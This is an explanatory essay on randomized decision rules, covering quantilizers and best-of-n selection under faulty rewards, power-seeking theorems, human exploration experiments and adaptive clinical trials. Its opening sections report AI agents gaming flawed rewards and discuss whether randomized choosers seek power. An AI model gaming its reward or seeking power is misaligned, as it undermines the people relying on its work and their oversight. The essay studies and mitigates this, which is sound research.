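Carey tested quantilizers in three games with deliberately faulty rewards. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should move forward without falling, but the measured reward was how far it leaned forward. An agent trained to maximize that reward leaned over and fell. In Video Pinball, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for doing so. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human games.

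The quantilizers did better than the maximizing agents in all three games. But only the Hopper quantilizer with q at 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation, and the quantilizers in Mountain Car and Video Pinball did somewhat worse. Video Pinball was the only game where the guarantee applied. Its training data included only 380 human games, so the top 1% was about four games, and a neural network trained on so few can easily fail to reproduce them.

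Best-of-n gives a similar limit with less computation. The chance that a particular answer appears among n draws is at most n times its base probability, so best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely. "Soft" best-of-n applies softmax to the n candidates instead of taking the top one. When scores lie between 0 and 1, this limits the increase to a factor of n or exp(1/τ), whichever is smaller.

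Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tried both on a program that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The program proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for progress and safety. Khattar and colleagues added errors to these predictions, either by adding noise of about 10 centimetres to the positions of objects or by making the arm in the simulator respond too weakly or too strongly. The robot being tested and its surroundings were also simulated.

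Across 60 tasks and all three kinds of error, choosing the best of 75 candidates instead of taking the first raised safe completions from 43.8% to 47.0% and reduced safety violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, the figures were 49.8% and 4.5%. Selection still helped on average, but the errors removed most of its safety benefit, and on some tasks selection did harm. When the robot had to place a banana and the simulated arm was too weak, violations rose from 40% to 80% as the number of candidates increased from 5 to 50. That comparison uses only ten attempts at each setting, and Khattar and colleagues chose it because it showed the problem clearly.

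Discarding every candidate that the simulator predicted to be unsafe didn't solve this. With noisy object positions, the number of unsafe decisions that passed this filter rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. A larger pool contains more movements that look safe and score well only because the prediction is wrong.

Soft selection helped a little more. The table shows results with 75 candidates at the temperatures that Khattar and colleagues highlight, out of the four they tested. Each cell gives safe completions, then violations.

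| Simulator error | Highest score | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% |
| Noisy positions | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% |

The highlighted temperature differed for each kind of error, and most of the gain disappeared at the highest temperature tested. With 600 attempts per setting, the 90% margin of error on safe completions is more than three percentage points either way. Choosing the most promising temperatures also introduces some selection error.

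*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) changes the scores instead of the temperature. It takes random network distillation, a method that rewarded game-playing agents for visiting unfamiliar screens, and uses it to penalize a language model's unfamiliar answers. With up to 512 candidates per question, the paper reports less reward hacking than with soft best-of-n, and little further benefit from combining the two. This makes sense if the scorer's worst errors are on unusual answers, though the penalty will also reject good answers that are unusual.

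Having experts label more answers may not correct the scorer, because a random sample can miss the rare errors that matter. In the earlier example with one trick answer in 1,000, a sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) tested such corrections on clinical notes and on a task designed to measure flattery. Correcting the scorer with labels on the model's own outputs left the reward hacking in place, but choosing what to label by another method, called envelope sampling, reduced it.

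### Power under randomized choice

Staying active, controlling resources and keeping options open help with many different goals, so a reward-maximizing agent may seek power whatever its reward is. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would be less likely to seek power if such plans are rare in its base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that randomizing alone doesn't make power-seeking less likely.

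In an example from Pac-Man, going left leads to death and going right leads to either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and an agent that always chooses the outcome with the highest utility survives under four of them. Softmax over the outcomes at a temperature of 1 makes survival more likely than death under the same four. Above a temperature of about 10.4, survival is more likely under all six, because the choice is nearly uniform and the agent survives in two of the three outcomes.

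Turner and Tadepalli proved a general version. Suppose one set of outcomes contains n copies of a smaller set, as the two fruits contain two copies of the single death. Of all the ways to reassign the same utilities to the outcomes, at least n times as many make the larger set more likely as make the smaller set more likely. This holds for softmax, quantilizing, taking the best of k random draws, choosing at random among outcomes above a threshold, and even minimizing utility.

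The theorem applies only if the chooser randomizes over final outcomes, which Turner and Tadepalli compare to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. The chooser must also be able to reach those outcomes. The deep Q-network never left the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of reward could have sent it elsewhere. The theorem also gives equal weight to every reassignment of utilities, while designers choose rewards for particular purposes. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results do not prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world.

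For quantilizers, the theorem also assumes a uniform base distribution. Suppose people choose a modest outcome 98% of the time and each of two power-seeking outcomes 1% of the time. The three outcomes have measured rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, in any order. Whatever the order, a 0.1-quantilizer seeks power at most 20% of the time, and softmax around this base at a temperature of 0.5 seeks power at most about 9% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, softmax is more likely than not to seek power under four of the six possible orders, the same number as for a maximizer.

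## Experiments on how people choose

R. Duncan Luce's 1959 theory of choice, the apparent origin of softmax, rests on the axiom that the ratio of two options' probabilities does not depend on which other options are available. Under this axiom, a diner who picks fish twice as often as chicken when those are the only dishes must still do so when beef is added, however popular the beef is.

A simple formula follows, provided every option has some chance. Pick any option r as a yardstick, and let v(a) be the ratio of option a's probability to r's when both are on offer. The axiom makes this ratio the same on every menu, so the probabilities on any menu are proportional to v. Since they add up to 1,

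P(a) = v(a) / [sum of v(b) over all options b on the menu].

Setting chicken's v to 1 gives fish a v of 2. If beef has a v of 3, the diner picks chicken one time in six, fish two times in six and beef three times in six.

The axiom doesn't determine how v depends on reward. Setting v equal to the average reward would satisfy it. In the earlier example, the actions worth 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 would then have probabilities of 53%, 40% and 7%. The exponential needs two more assumptions, which Pitis states in his derivation: the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values, and a better action is always more likely to be chosen.

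Suppose a lead of 0.2 makes one action three times as likely as another. If A leads B by 0.2 and B leads C by 0.2, then A is nine times as likely as C, so a lead of 0.4 must always make an action nine times as likely. Adding two leads therefore multiplies their odds, and the only increasing functions that turn sums into products are exponentials. The rule in this example is softmax at a temperature of 0.18. The argument needs three actions because two actions give only one ratio, which leaves nothing to multiply it by.

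Epsilon-greedy violates the axiom. At ε = 0.1, it takes the action worth 0.6 nineteen times as often as the one worth 0.1 when only those two are available, but equally often when the action worth 0.8 is added. Thompson sampling also violates it. In Pitis's example, action a is worth 2 or 5 with equal probability, b is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability, and c is always worth 3. When only a and b are available, a has the higher draw three times as often as b. Adding c reduces the ratio to two, because c wins when a draws 2 and b draws 0, which a would otherwise have won, but c never wins when b would have.

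### Copies of an option

The economist Gérard Debreu published the best-known objection to Luce's axiom in 1960. In the version told by Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, a traveller can take a yellow bus, a red bus or a train, and is equally likely to choose either option from any pair. The axiom then implies that the traveller chooses each option with probability one third when all three are available. Adding a bus of another colour therefore cuts the train's share from a half to a third under the axiom, although a traveller who doesn't care about colour would presumably still take the train about half the time. Gul and colleagues add that experiments have found systematic violations of Luce's model.

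Pitis gives the example of a language model that chooses among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Softmax puts 91% of the probability on the paraphrases and 9% on the one answer that differs.

Copying a bad action also raises its total share of turns. In the earlier example, softmax at a temperature of 0.2 takes the action worth 0.1 on 2.2% of turns. With twenty versions of that action, their combined share is 31%, and the average reward falls from 0.73 to 0.55. Under epsilon-greedy with an epsilon of 0.1, the same copies raise the bad action's share from 3.3% to 9.1%, and no number of copies could raise it above 10%. Lowering the softmax temperature to 0.1 reduces the twenty versions' share to 1.6%, but at any fixed temperature, enough copies would take most of the turns.

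The usual remedy, the nested logit model, sorts similar options into groups. The chooser first picks a group and then an option within it, with a separate temperature for each step. Adding a copy of an option then mainly reduces the probability of choosing the others in its group, but someone has to decide which options count as similar.

### Chance and choice

Luce wanted to describe human behaviour, while Pitis asks what an agent should do. Standard decision theory seems to give an agent no reason to use softmax. Its independence axiom makes a gamble worth exactly the weighted average of its outcomes, so an agent gains nothing by mixing a good action with a worse one. Yet many learning programs add the entropy bonus described earlier, which raises the value of the softmax choice in the running example from 0.73 to 0.87.

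Pitis resolves the conflict by separating chance, meaning the gambles that the environment imposes, from the agent's own choices. Independence applies to chance. When the agent chooses, the ability to choose can have value of its own, so a menu can be worth more than a lottery with the same probabilities. He then assumes that these choices follow Luce's axiom, in the form that depends on differences in value, and adds a second axiom that the probability of taking an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.

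If the agent also chooses better actions more often, and improving an option never makes a menu worse, then the agent must use softmax at some temperature τ. The menu's value must be τ × ln[sum of exp(Q(a)/τ)], which equals the average reward plus the entropy bonus. In the running example, removing the best action lowers the menu's value from 0.867 to 0.616. With this loss of 0.251, the axiom's formula gives the action a probability of 1 − exp(−0.251/0.2), or 71.5%, which is also its softmax probability.

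Pitis acknowledges that the second axiom is a strong assumption and that much of the result depends on it. He also assumes, rather than derives, that choosing has value. Copies are a problem here too, because they raise a menu's value without giving the agent anything new. At a temperature of 0.2, a menu of ten copies of an action worth 0.5 has a value of 0.96. The axioms also don't fix the temperature, because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards.

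Luce's axiom is hard to test on people because the classic tests need choices from every possible menu or every pair of options. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, point out that real datasets usually contain neither, and they work out what the rule implies for any collection of menus. Most experiments on exploration instead compare how well different choice rules fit a long series of choices.

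### Guessing lights and drifting slot machines

In laboratory studies from the 1930s to the 1950s, psychologists had people guess repeatedly which of two lights would come on next. When one light came on 70% of the time, people tended to guess it about 70% of the time. They were right on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of turns, though they could have been right on 70% by always guessing the more frequent light. *Pallidal neuromodulation of the explore/exploit trade-off in decision-making* describes the same habit, called probability matching, in tasks where people choose between options for reward.

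Exploration can't easily explain matching in the guessing task, because people see which light comes on whatever they guess. They may have been looking for a pattern in the sequence. Matching fits Luce's formula if v is the success rate, but softmax only approximates it. With a temperature of 0.47, softmax chooses the more frequent light 70% of the time when the lights' rates are 70% and 30%, as matching does. When the rates are 90% and 10%, the same temperature gives 84%, while matching gives 90%.

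Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006), in *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, used a task where exploration is useful. Fourteen people in a brain scanner chose repeatedly among four slot machines for points that they could exchange for money. Each machine's average payoff drifted at random, so a machine that had been poor might have improved since the last try. In interviews afterwards, eleven people said they mostly chose the machine they thought best but occasionally tried the others to check.

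Daw and colleagues fitted three models to the choices. The models estimated the machines' payoffs, and the uncertainty of those estimates, in the same way, but used different choice rules: epsilon-greedy, softmax, and softmax with a bonus for uncertain machines. Softmax fitted far better than epsilon-greedy, which suggests that people who left the best-looking machine usually went to another good one. In the third model, the best-fitting bonus was close to zero.

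Daw and colleagues called a choice exploratory if the fitted softmax model ranked another machine higher. By this definition, 1,515 of 4,161 choices (36%) were exploratory. The frontopolar cortex, a region at the very front of the brain, was more active during these choices. Daw and colleagues suggested that it helps people override the tendency to exploit.

The experiment was small, but other researchers have since used the task. In *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, people made 300 choices on each of three days, after taking a placebo or one of two drugs that affect dopamine. On average, they chose the best machine 22% of the time on the first trial, 49% after five trials, and about 68% over the whole task.

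### Exploring for information

Daw and colleagues might have found no uncertainty bonus because of their experiment's design. People choose rewarding machines more often and so learn more about them, which leaves them more uncertain about the machines with low estimated rewards. Someone drawn to uncertainty will then often make the same choices as someone who chooses at random.

*Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) controlled what people knew before they chose. Each game in its Horizon Task has two new slot machines with fixed average payoffs. The player first makes four forced choices, which show either two payoffs from each machine or one from one machine and three from the other. The player then gets either one free choice (a short horizon) or six (a long horizon). The analysis uses only the first free choice,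 so players with short and long horizons have the same kind of evidence.

Suppose the machine with one payoff gave 50 points and the other averaged 52 over three, with payoffs that typically vary by 8 points either way. If all averages were equally likely at the start, the less familiar machine would have about a 41% chance of being better. With one choice left, the player should take the machine that averaged 52. With six left, trying the less familiar machine gives up 2 points on average but may show that it is the better one for the remaining five choices.

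Wilson and colleagues found that people explore in two ways, and do more of both when more choices remain. In directed exploration, they favour the machine they know less about, much as a UCB method does. In random exploration, they choose the machine with the lower average more often, even when they have seen two results from each machine, as softmax would at a higher temperature. To reproduce both effects, a model needs an information bonus and a temperature that rises with the number of choices left.

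A recent replication, *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (Wang and Wilson, 2026), found the same pattern in 80 students who played an average of 154 games each. The main analysis left out 15 students who did no better than chance, but including them didn't change the main results. Among the other 65, both the preference for the less familiar machine and the share of choices that went to the machine with the lower average rose clearly with the horizon. A review by Wilson, Bonawitz and colleagues reports that many species use both kinds of exploration.

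Directed and random exploration seem to depend partly on different brain processes. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* reports that inhibiting this region with magnetic stimulation reduced directed exploration but not random exploration. The same region was more active during the choices that Daw and colleagues' softmax model treated as random, so some of those choices may have been attempts to gain information.

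Uncertainty also affects both directed and random exploration. In *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, 31 people chose between options labeled as safe, with a constant payoff, or risky, with a varying one. Directed exploration depended on the difference in uncertainty between the options, and random exploration depended on their combined uncertainty. Thompson sampling's choices also become more random as combined uncertainty grows. If two estimates differ by 2 points and have typical errors of 8 and 4.6, it chooses the option with the higher estimate 59% of the time, compared with 76% if both errors are 2.

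Evidence for an information bonus is less consistent than these results suggest. *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration* analyzed a harder task, where a first choice affects which options come next. It found a bonus that was usually above zero, but in some datasets a model without the bonus fitted about as well. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012), in *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, propose that people want both to learn about the unknown and to avoid it because it may be dangerous. If so, an average bonus near zero could result from two strong effects that cancel out.

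### The hot stove effect

People who avoid an option stop receiving evidence about it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed how this alone can make a learner look averse to risk. This is called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either.

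Suppose a safe option always pays 0, and a risky one pays 2 or −1 with equal probability, for an average of 0.5. Many people try the risky option once and then keep taking it as long as their average from it is not negative. Half of them lose 1 the first time and never return. Others win at first but abandon the option after later losses, and 62% eventually give it up. If the risky option had paid a steady 0.5, everyone would have kept taking it.

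In this example, people correct estimates that are too high but not those that are too low. This produces an error even though nobody dislikes risk or misremembers anything. After the first trial, half the people value the risky option at 2 and half at −1, which averages to the correct 0.5. Only those who value it at 2 try it again on the next turn, and their average estimate falls to 1.25 while the others stay at −1. The average over everyone is now 0.125. People can undervalue new activities in the same way, because first attempts often go badly for lack of practice.

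Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces this bias. If everyone in the example had to try the risky option twice before judging it, only a quarter would then give it up, instead of half. But slow learners also stay longer with options that really are bad.

Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extended the argument to learners who choose a disappointing option less often but don't avoid it entirely, as softmax choosers do. At a temperature of 1, those who lost on their first trial take the risky option again 27% of the time, and those who won do so 88% of the time. After the second trial, the average estimate is 0.27, closer to the truth than under the stricter rule but still too low. So people who avoid a risky option in an experiment may do so because they had a bad start, not because they dislike risk in general.

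### What a fitted temperature measures

A fitted temperature rises whenever people choose an option that the model ranks lower, whether because they are exploring, because they made a mistake, or because the model's estimates are wrong. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* notes that the same equations describe a person whose finger sometimes slips and a person who deliberately explores by epsilon-greedy, so we can't tell them apart from their choices alone.

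The Horizon Task helps separate exploration from other causes of random-looking choices, because exploration is useless when only one choice remains. Such choices in the short games, where one choice remains, must therefore have another cause, and only their increase in the long games could come from exploration. Some of that increase could still be mistakes, since the best choice is harder to work out when six choices remain.

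Experiments can also separate gathering evidence from earning rewards. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave people four buttons. One lit up red 90% of the time and the others did so 50% of the time. Players tried buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds, and then named the one they thought was biased. Only the final answer counted, so nobody had a reason to exploit. The 46 people who completed all 100 games were right about 61% of the time, compared with 68% for the best possible strategy. They lost less accuracy through poor choices of which buttons to test than any language model in the comparison did.

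Wang and Wilson looked for hidden causes behind choices that seemed random. Unknown to the players, each set of forced choices and payoffs appeared in two games several minutes apart. If someone chooses the option with the lower average 20% of the time by chance, their two choices should differ in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of pairs. If the choice is determined by some feature of the payoffs that the model ignores, the two choices should always agree. The players' choices differed in some pairs, but in fewer than chance alone would produce. Wang and Wilson estimate that the payoffs on display accounted for 14% of the variability, with a range of 5% to 29%.

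That estimate is a minimum, because in simulations their method recovered only about two thirds of the true size of this hidden effect. The remaining 86% isn't all chance, since it also includes anything that differed between the two games, such as where the player was looking or what had happened in the previous game.

Both parts of the variability grew by a similar proportion when more choices remained. Wang and Wilson suggest that people give reward less weight in long games. In their model, halving the weight on reward has the same effect on the balance between reward and noise as doubling all the noise, so the two can't be told apart from choices alone. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* also used response times, and found that most of the change came from a weaker reward signal relative to noise. Older adults explore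 less at random, and *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* suggests that this is due to how much evidence they need before choosing.

A person can also appear to have a temperature while choosing without randomness. Suppose someone always repeats an option that has just paid and always switches when it hasn't. With two options that pay 70% and 30% of the time, this person takes the better one on 70% of turns, and softmax fits that with a temperature of 0.47. If the rates are 90% and 50%, the better option gets 83% of choices and the fitted temperature is 0.25. At 50% and 10%, the better option gets 64% and the fitted temperature is 0.68. The person's rule and the 40-point gap between the options are the same in all three cases, but the fitted temperature changes. This may be one reason temperatures fitted to laboratory games carry over so poorly from one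 game to another.

People don't follow this rule strictly, but they may use a related one. Animals looking for food often stay in one place until it yields too little, then move on, without comparing it to every alternative. In *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks*, Zid, Laurie and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do the same even when comparing is easy. In the main experiment, 258 people made 300 choices online between two decks of cards and earned two cents for every ace. The share of aces in each deck drifted over time.

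Softmax depends only on the difference between the decks, so it predicts the same amount of switching when their odds of reward are 80% and 75% as when they are 20% and 15%. If people instead used a threshold between these pairs, they would stay in the first case and switch in the second. The players did switch more when both decks were poor. For 118 of 254 people, the value of the deck they had just chosen clearly predicted whether they would stay. If people were comparing the decks, a better current deck would make them stay and a better alternative would make them leave, but only three people showed both effects. Many individual effects may have been too small to detect, but the overall result was the same when Zid and colleagues replaced the decks' true odds with the estimates of an ideal learner.

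A simple threshold model also fitted the choices better than a standard learning model that compares values. It scored 47,675 against 49,840 on a measure that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better. Four people took the same deck all 300 times, which happened in 0.7% of simulated sessions under the threshold model and 0.016% under the standard one. The threshold model also fitted better in four other experiments, including one where the two decks' chances always added to 100%, so each card from one deck also gave evidence about the other.

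The threshold model's advantage shrinks against better versions of the standard model. A version that also allowed for people's tendency to repeat earlier choices scored 47,351 and beat the simple threshold model. Adding the same tendency to the threshold model put it ahead again, but the median scores for individual players were then almost tied, at 168.64 and 168.85. In simulations, agents that compared the decks earned more than agents with a threshold, but Zid and colleagues found no sign that the people who behaved most like foragers did any worse than others.

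## Clinical trials and online services

In most clinical trials, a patient's chance of receiving each treatment stays the same throughout. In response-adaptive randomization, investigators change these chances as results arrive, so that later patients are more likely to get the treatment that has done better so far. Statisticians have studied the idea since Thompson proposed his method in the 1930s. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020) note in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* that published opinions on its usefulness still differ.

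### The play-the-winner urn

In 1969 the statistician Marvin Zelen proposed a rule called play the winner: after a success, give the next patient the same treatment, and after a failure, switch. A doctor who knows the last result then knows what the next patient will get, and this may affect which patients the doctor enrols. In 1978 L. J. Wei and Stephen Durham added randomness by means of an imaginary urn, which starts with equal numbers of balls for treatments A and B. For each patient, the investigators

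1. draw a ball at random, give the treatment it stands for, and put the ball back;
2. add a ball for that treatment if it succeeds, or for the other treatment if it fails.

This rule favours past success only mildly. Let s(A) and s(B) be the treatments' success rates, and let a be the share of balls for A. In the long run, a must equal the chance that the next added ball is for A, so

a = a × s(A) + (1 − a) × (1 − s(B)).

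With success rates of 70% and 50%, a is 62.5%, so 37.5% of patients continue to get the worse treatment however long the trial lasts. This results in 7.5 avoidable failures per 100 patients, compared with 10 under equal allocation. Thompson sampling would give the worse treatment to a shrinking share of patients.

Early luck can also leave the urn with more balls for the worse treatment. If the urn starts with one ball for each of these treatments, this is the case after ten patients about 18% of the time. The imbalance tends to correct itself, because each failure of the treatment with more balls adds a ball for the other.

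### Twelve newborns in Michigan

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps a patient's blood through a machine that adds oxygen, which lets damaged lungs rest. In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985) tested it on newborns whose risk of death they estimated at 80% or more. They felt they had to run a randomized trial but were reluctant to withhold a treatment that might save lives. The urn suited the trial because they usually knew each infant's outcome within days.

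They started with one ball for each treatment.

| Infant | Balls (ECMO, conventional) | Treatment drawn | Chance of that draw | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | ECMO | 1/2 | survived |
| 2 | 2, 1 | conventional | 1/3 | died |
| 3 | 3, 1 | ECMO | 3/4 | survived |
| 4 to 10 | 4, 1 rising to 10, 1 | ECMO each time | 4/5 rising to 10/11 | all survived |

The investigators planned to stop drawing once they had added ten balls of one kind, which happened after the tenth infant. Two more infants then received ECMO without a draw, and both survived. In total, all eleven infants on ECMO survived, and the one infant on conventional care died.

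Such an unbalanced trial was likely from the start. If ECMO always worked and conventional care always failed, the urn would assign an average of two infants in ten to conventional care, and 36% of the time it would assign at most one. Bartlett and colleagues concede that starting with two or three pairs of balls would have been better. With three pairs, the chance of assigning at most one infant to conventional care falls to 13%.

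Statisticians disagreed about how strong the evidence was. If the treatments made no difference, the second infant would have died and the other nine would have lived on either one. The urn would then have produced this exact sequence of treatments with probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 3/11, or 1 in 22. An ordinary exact test on all twelve infants doesn't account for the urn, and gives a probability of 1 in 12 that the only death would fall on the only infant in conventional care. By convention, only the first figure is significant, and barely. Both depend on the one infant who died, who may have been sicker than the rest.

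Bartlett and colleagues wrote that the study "proves" that ECMO improves survival, but most of their evidence came from patients outside the trial. Before their unit used ECMO, more than 90% of infants who met the entry criteria had died. After the trial, ten more infants met the criteria. The eight who received ECMO survived, and the two who did not receive it died. From nineteen consecutive ECMO survivors, Bartlett and colleagues calculated with 99% confidence that ECMO saves at least 78.5% of such infants. Conventional care would have to save nearly four in five to match that. The argument is strong if the old death rate still applied, but a randomized trial is supposed to make that assumption unnecessary.

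Lung recovery was also the only outcome used to update the urn. Three of the eleven survivors died later, one at 18 months, after a brain haemorrhage during ECMO. Of the other two, one had a defect of the veins from the lungs and one had a muscle disease, neither diagnosed before treatment. At least four children showed developmental delay or mild neurological problems, though these may have come from lack of oxygen before treatment.

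The trial also raised ethical objections. The investigators asked parents for consent only after the draw, and only if the draw was for ECMO. A commentary in the same journal, *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation and the Play the Winner Rule*, noted, however, that some observers consider conventional trials less than ideal ethically.

### The later ECMO trials

A Boston trial published in 1989 used equal allocation between ECMO and conventional care until four infants had died in either group. Four of ten infants died on conventional care and none of nine on ECMO. The next twenty infants all had ECMO, and nineteen survived. Six infants survived on conventional care, whereas the historical death rate of 80% or higher implied two at most, so Bartlett and colleagues had probably relied on figures that were too pessimistic.

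A larger British trial, published in 1996, used equal allocation throughout. Of 93 infants in the ECMO group, 30 died, compared with 54 of 92 in the conventional care group. ECMO saved lives, as Bartlett and colleagues had concluded, but the gap in survival was 26 percentage points, much smaller than the 80 points they had assumed when planning their trial. A later retrospective, *The Story of ECMO*, nevertheless calls the 1985 trial the critical one. Doctors had evidently found the run of survivors persuasive, even though the trial provided almost no evidence about conventional care.

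### Patient benefit and precision

The main argument for shifting patients toward the treatment that seems better is that fewer of them get the worse one. But shifting them usually makes the comparison less precise, because the average from a small group is noisy.

If the British trial had given ECMO to two thirds of infants from the start, then at the same death rates it would have needed about 212 infants instead of 185 to be equally precise, and about 87 of them would have died. With the equal split, 84 of the 185 infants died. If the next 27 had all received ECMO, about 9 of them would also have died, for a total of 93 deaths among 212 infants. The shift would therefore have saved about six of these infants, but doctors elsewhere would have waited longer for the result.

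The balance depends on how many patients are outside the trial. For a rare disease, most of the people who will ever benefit may be in the trial, so shifting them towards the better treatment matters a lot. For a common disease, a quick and reliable answer matters more. Shifting patients also makes more sense when a trial compares many treatments, because patients moved away from poor treatments improve the estimates for the promising ones.

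### Drift over time

A shift in allocation can create a false difference between treatments if patients' prospects change during the trial. Suppose two treatments are equally good. The first 100 patients are split evenly between them, and half survive. By chance, early results favour the new treatment, so 80 of the next 100 patients get it, but by then better nursing has raised survival to 70% on both. When the results are pooled, the new treatment looks better because a larger share of its patients had the better nursing.

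| | New treatment | Old treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 25 of 50 survive | 25 of 50 survive |
| Next 100 patients | 56 of 80 survive | 14 of 20 survive |
| Total | 62% survive | 56% survive |

The new treatment appears six or seven points better because more of its patients enrolled late in the trial. Comparing patients only within each period removes the error here, but it requires analysts to divide the trial into suitable periods.

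REMAP-CAP, an international trial in intensive care units, used this kind of adjustment during the Covid-19 pandemic. It is a platform trial, which tests several treatments under one protocol and can add or drop them during the trial. Allocation starts even. After interim analyses, a treatment's share of new patients can rise with the current probability that it is best, much as in Thompson sampling. The investigators adjusted for the two-week period in which each patient joined.

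In results published in 2021, 28% of critically ill patients who received the arthritis drug tocilizumab died in hospital, compared with 36% of the control group. The groups had 353 and 402 patients respectively, so adaptive allocation can't have contributed much to that comparison. The trial shows that a study can include adaptive allocation and still produce a convincing result, but it provides little evidence that adaptive allocation saved lives.

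### What regulators accept

*E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), published in the United States by the FDA, is the current international proposal from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. The proposal applies mainly to confirmatory trials, the late-stage tests that support a drug's approval.

ICH accepts that response-adaptive randomization can expose fewer participants to an inferior treatment, but asks sponsors to fix the procedure in advance and justify it. Its main concern is drift, especially in long trials or during a fast-changing epidemic. One remedy in the E20 draft is to change the allocation at only one or a few interim analyses, then combine the stages with weights chosen beforehand. Another is to rerun the random allocation many times with the patients' outcomes unchanged, as in the 1-in-22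 calculation for ECMO. ICH warns that a trial analysed this way may have less power to detect a real benefit than one with fixed allocation.

An algorithm that follows efficacy alone may assign too few patients to a treatment that works slightly less well but is much safer, leaving too little information about it. Anyone who sees the allocation change can guess which treatment is ahead, so the sponsor should not be involved in making the change. The draft discourages Zelen's original rule because staff can predict the next allocation.

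ICH endorsed the draft E20 guideline on 25 June 2025, and the European Union took comments until 30 November, according to *ICH E20 Draft Guideline on Adaptive Design for Clinical Trials*. RAPS's *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20* quotes an industry comment that many of the draft's considerations apply equally to conventional trials. E20 was still a draft after ICH's June 2026 assembly, where ICH adopted an annex on good clinical practice as a final guideline, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*. Existing regional guidance stays valid until ICH agrees on a final version.

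### Why the averages come out too low

Even without drift, adaptive choice tends to make each option's average too low under natural conditions, as Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*. A trial that collects more data on treatments that show early promise is one example.

Suppose arms A and B each give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The chooser tries each arm once, then picks the arm that did better for the third trial, tossing a coin if they tied.

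| First results | Chance that A gets the third trial | A's expected final average |
|---|---|---|
| A pays 1, B pays 0 | 100% | 0.75 |
| A pays 0, B pays 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Both pay 1 | 50% | 0.875 |
| Both pay 0 | 50% | 0.125 |

The four cases are equally likely, so A's expected final average is 0.4375, although its true average is 0.5. As in the hot stove effect, A is more likely to get a correcting trial after a good start than after a bad one.

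B's average is too low by the same amount, but the higher of the two final averages has an expected value of 0.69. An investigator who reports only the winner will therefore usually overstate how good it is, which is the winner's curse again.

The estimated difference between arms can also be slightly off. If A gives a reward 70% of the time and B 50%, their expected averages are 0.6475 and 0.4375. B's average falls further below its true rate than A's does, so the expected difference is 0.21 instead of 0.20.

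### Correcting with recorded probabilities

An analyst can remove this bias if the chooser randomized and recorded the probability of each choice. Suppose the leading arm now gets the third trial with probability 0.9 and the other arm with probability 0.1. A's plain average is still too low, at 0.45. As in EXP3, the analyst divides the third trial's reward by the probability of the arm that produced it and counts 0 for the other arm. A's corrected result for the third trial then averages 0.1 × (0.5/0.1) = 0.5 if A was behind and 0.9 × (0.5/0.9) = 0.5 if it was ahead. Averaging this with A's first result gives 0.5 in expectation, the true value.

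The correction makes the estimate noisier. A reward of 1 from the trailing arm counts as 10, and the corrected result for that arm has 19 times the variance of an ordinary trial. A method that strongly favours arms with high past reward therefore produces data that are hard to correct. The correction can't be applied to greedy choice or plain UCB, because it divides by each arm's probability of being chosen, and these methods give every arm but one a probability of zero.

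Nie and colleagues propose another correction based on selective inference, a set of statistical methods that account for how earlier results determined which data the analyst has. The correction reduced bias and estimation error in their experiments.

### News articles at Yahoo

Online services can test choice rules on far more people than a clinical trial can, usually with much less at stake in each choice. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) describes an early example, the Today Module, a panel on Yahoo's front page that showed four articles and highlighted one. Human editors maintained a pool of articles and refreshed it hourly. For some visitors, called the "random bucket", Yahoo drew articles from the pool at random. The reward was 1 if the visitor clicked on the highlighted article and 0 otherwise.

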